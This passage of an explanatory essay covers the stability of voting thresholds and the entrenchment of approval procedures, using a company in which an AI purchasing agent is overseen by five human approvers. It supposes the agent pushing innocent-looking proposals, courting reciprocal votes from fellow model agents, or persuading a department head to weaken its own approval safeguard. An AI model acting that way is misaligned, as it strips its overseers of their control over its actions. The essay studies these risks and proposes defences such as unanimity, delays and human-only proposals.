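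One of their examples has ten voters. Six favour change 99% of the time, and the other four 1% of the time. The ideal threshold for changes is four votes for the first group and eight for the second. A simple majority is six votes, so the six can lower the threshold to four by themselves. But the four cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. At seven, the six who want a lower threshold are one vote short.

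Sometimes no threshold lasts. In a second example, voters A, B and C each have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, D has a 3/8 chance and E has a 3/16 chance. A, B and C prefer a threshold of 2 votes, D prefers 3 and E prefers 4.

| Votes needed now | Who would change the threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 2 |
| 2 | D and E | 3 |
| 3 | A, B and C | 2 |
| 4 | A, B, C and D | 3 |
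| 5 | All five | 4 |

In every row, enough voters want a different threshold to adopt it, so this group would keep switching between 2 and 3. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 raises A's, B's and C's chances of getting their way by only 0.2 percentage points each, but lowers D's by 11 points and E's by 25. A proposer who wants to weaken a threshold may therefore need to offer a majority only a tiny benefit.

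The model's remedy is a separate rule for changing the voting rule. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing the threshold, is always self-stable, because at least one voter will have no reason to support any given increase or decrease. Requiring two thirds to change the threshold, as many societies do, does not always work.

The separate rule also has to cover every way of making the change. California used to require two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement by ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 cut it to 55%. The proposition passed with 53.4% of the vote, too little to pass a school bond under either threshold.

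Barbera and Jackson assume that every vote counts equally. Gafni drops that assumption and lets a group vote on who has a say. Suppose each of five approvers is equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others. Under simple majority, each gets their way 69% of the time. If three of them vote to remove the other two, the three each get their way 75% of the time.

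Gafni proves that, for a broad class of voting rules and under these assumptions about preferences, only a dictatorship is certain to survive if indifferent voters might vote either way. This result assumes short-sighted voters, but an approver who expects to be removed next has a reason to refuse the first removal. Gafni also shows that almost any reasonable rule can last if voters hold the right beliefs about future decisions. In a further extension, larger groups are more stable when members care more about reaching correct decisions than about taking resources for themselves. This is somewhat reassuring for a panel whose members gain nothing personally from a spending limit.

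### Language models and NomicLaw

*NomicLaw* (Asutosh Hota and Jussi Jokinen, 2025), an experiment named after Suber's game, gave groups of language-model agents four legal dilemmas about AI, one of them about a self-driving car collision. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent earned 10 points if its proposal won and 5 if it tied.

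Some groups contained ten different models and others contained five copies of one model. The mixed groups failed to choose a winner in 30 of 120 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. When another agent had voted for them in the previous round, copies returned the vote 45% of the time, compared with 16% for agents in the mixed groups. Copies of Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87% of the time.

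The difference in group size explains some of this, because an agent voting at random would choose itself, or any particular colleague, twice as often in a group of five as in a group of ten. The copies were also run only once per dilemma for each model. Even so, an agent that needs votes to lower a threshold could benefit from colleagues that return favours.

Unlike players of Nomic, the agents in NomicLaw could not change the voting procedure or the scoring. They voted on rules for imaginary cases, and those rules were never executed, so no agent had to live under a bad one. The public goods experiment came closer, since its agents did live under the rules they adopted. But Niranjani and colleagues asked those agents only whether to add, modify or repeal rules in their "behavioral guidelines", and did not invite them to change the majority vote itself. A direct test would let agents vote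 on the voting threshold and then play later rounds under the one they chose.

### Legislatures and citizens' initiatives

Field evidence comes from the 26 US states where citizens can collect signatures to put a law on the ballot or force a vote on repealing one. These rights let citizens compete with the legislature in proposing laws. Nearly every state requires voters to approve constitutional amendments, so a legislature that wants to restrict these rights in the constitution needs the approval of the voters who hold them.

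John Matsusaka (2025), in *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024*, collected every such amendment that these legislatures proposed over 70 years.

| Effect on citizens' initiatives and referendums | Proposed | Approved by voters |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to use | 78 | 44 (56%) |
| Easier to use | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Neutral or mixed | 15 | 15 (100%) |

Legislatures proposed restricting these rights more than four times as often as expanding them, averaging 2.2 proposed restrictions every two years. The most common kind of restriction made it harder to collect enough signatures. Citizens proposed changes to these rights by initiative less often, and mostly to expand them.

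Ratification stopped 34 of the 78 restrictions, but voters still accepted three times as many restrictions as expansions. The 56% approval rate does not measure how carefully voters examined the restrictions, because legislatures probably proposed the ones they expected to pass. Some restrictions may also have been sensible, such as those that keep frivolous proposals off the ballot.

In 2023 Ohio's Republican legislators called a special election in August on Issue 1, which would have raised the share of votes needed for constitutional amendments from 50% to 60%. The timing was plainly strategic, because voters were due to decide on an abortion-rights amendment that November. Issue 1's sponsors said they wanted to stop special interests from buying their way into the constitution, but one of its leading supporters said at a campaign event that it was "100% about" keeping the abortion amendment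 out. Voters rejected Issue 1 and then passed the abortion amendment.

In the same year, Democratic legislators in California proposed an ordinary bill, AB 421, which did not need voters' approval. One of its provisions would have cut the time for collecting initiative signatures from 180 days to 90. The legislature removed all the main provisions before passing it. Matsusaka's figures leave out bills of this kind, so they understate how often legislatures try to restrict these rights.

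Matsusaka also tested whether legislatures proposed restrictions when they had the most to gain, for example when the ruling party was likely to keep power but lose the support of the median voter. He found little evidence that they did. His measures may have been too crude to detect such motives, or some legislators may have believed that elected representatives make better laws. Either way, a safeguard can weaken over decades without anyone planning it.

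### Protecting the procedure

An institution can protect its safeguards by fixing them permanently, by making them harder to change than other rules, or by letting only humans propose changes to them.

A fixed top level, like the one in Artikis's protocols, is the most reliable protection against persuasion, fatigue and clever packaging, but it protects only the rules the designers put there. If the company fixes the number of votes required but lets the panel's membership change, the agent can try to change who is on the panel. The fixed level has to include who the approvers are, what counts as approval, who may declare an emergency and who can edit the software that enforces the rules. New Mexico's experience suggests that it also has to include the clause that makes it fixed.

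The company could allow changes to its approval procedure, but only if all five approvers agree. That would probably have stopped the "minor changes" proposal, which only four approvers supported. But this works only if the company recognises which proposals change the procedure. It should count a proposal as a change of procedure, whatever its title, if it would let any later change pass with the consent of fewer or different people.

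Software can apply this test when the rules are precise enough. Five approvers can form only 31 groups of one or more people, so a program can list which groups could pass each kind of change under the current rules and under the proposed ones. It can also show the approvers the most extreme rule that could pass under the new procedure, which in the earlier example was a limit of 12. Larger systems are much harder to check. The blockchain Cardano lets its members change the conditions for approving later changes. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) lists as open questions whether such changes should be harder to make, and whether anyone can prove that at least one body can always propose amendments.

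Delaying changes to the procedure helps against a proposer with a particular goal in mind. If Issue 1 had passed, it would have applied to a vote three months later. The company could apply any new procedure only to proposals submitted at least six months after the procedure passes, so that an agent could not weaken a safeguard and immediately take advantage of the change.

If only humans can propose changes to the safeguards, the agent can't start the sequence itself. AgentCity's design applies this rule to its foundational contracts. Approvers then don't have to spot the trap in an innocent-looking proposal from the agent. But the agent could still persuade a department head who wants faster orders to submit the proposal, and the sponsors in Ohio and California were all human. The company would also lose some useful warnings if agents couldn't report a safeguard that had stopped working.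 It can let them report the problem, with evidence, and leave the drafting to people who don't depend on the agents for the wording.

### Does a fixed level preserve its designers' mistakes?

People who write rules at the start know less than people who have lived under them, so a level of rules that nobody can change preserves early mistakes along with the protection. Suppose the company permanently requires the signatures of five named approvers, and one of them resigns. Nobody can then approve anything or change the signature rule.

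Institutions that are too rigid may also lose control of how they change. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, were never amended. Amendments needed the consent of every state, and the states eventually replaced the whole document through a process that the Articles did not allow.

Making rules merely harder to change has drawbacks too. Michael Gilbert, in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argues that when people's preferences keep moving in one direction, protected rules eventually become as unstable as ordinary ones, "only less popular". Suppose the purchasing limit is 5, changing it takes four of the five approvers' votes, and each approver's ideal rises by 1 every year. After one year, only three approvers want more than 5, so the limit stays at 5. After two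 years, the ideals are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and four approvers can agree on 6. If they go only as far as the most cautious of the four wants, the limit then rises by 1 every year, as it would under simple majority, but stays 1 below the median approver's ideal.

Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, adds that some costs of changing a rule don't depend on the size of the change. Retraining staff might cost as much for a $500 increase as for a $5,000 one. Updating a badly outdated rule is then worth the cost only if it is done in one large change, but a strict procedure tends to allow only small ones.

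These drawbacks are a good reason to keep the protected part short. A spending limit should be easy to adjust as prices and suppliers change. The requirement that someone other than the agent approve the limit is less likely to go out of date, and a company that does outgrow the requirement can reasonably take several months to decide whether to change it.

Another reply is that a level can be fixed for agents without being fixed for everyone. Richard Albert's *Constitutional Handcuffs* (2017) proposes giving citizens "the key to unlock" constitutional provisions that ordinary amendment cannot reach. Suber agrees that no generation should bind its successors irrevocably, but adds that ignoring a protection people deliberately voted for is arguably just as undemocratic. The purchasing company's board of directors could hold this power over the protected rules. It would review them once a year,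 using a draft that no agent had written, and could replace a departed approver at any time. The board would have no more time to read than other ratifiers, but it would have only a page or two of rules to review, on a date the agent did not choose.
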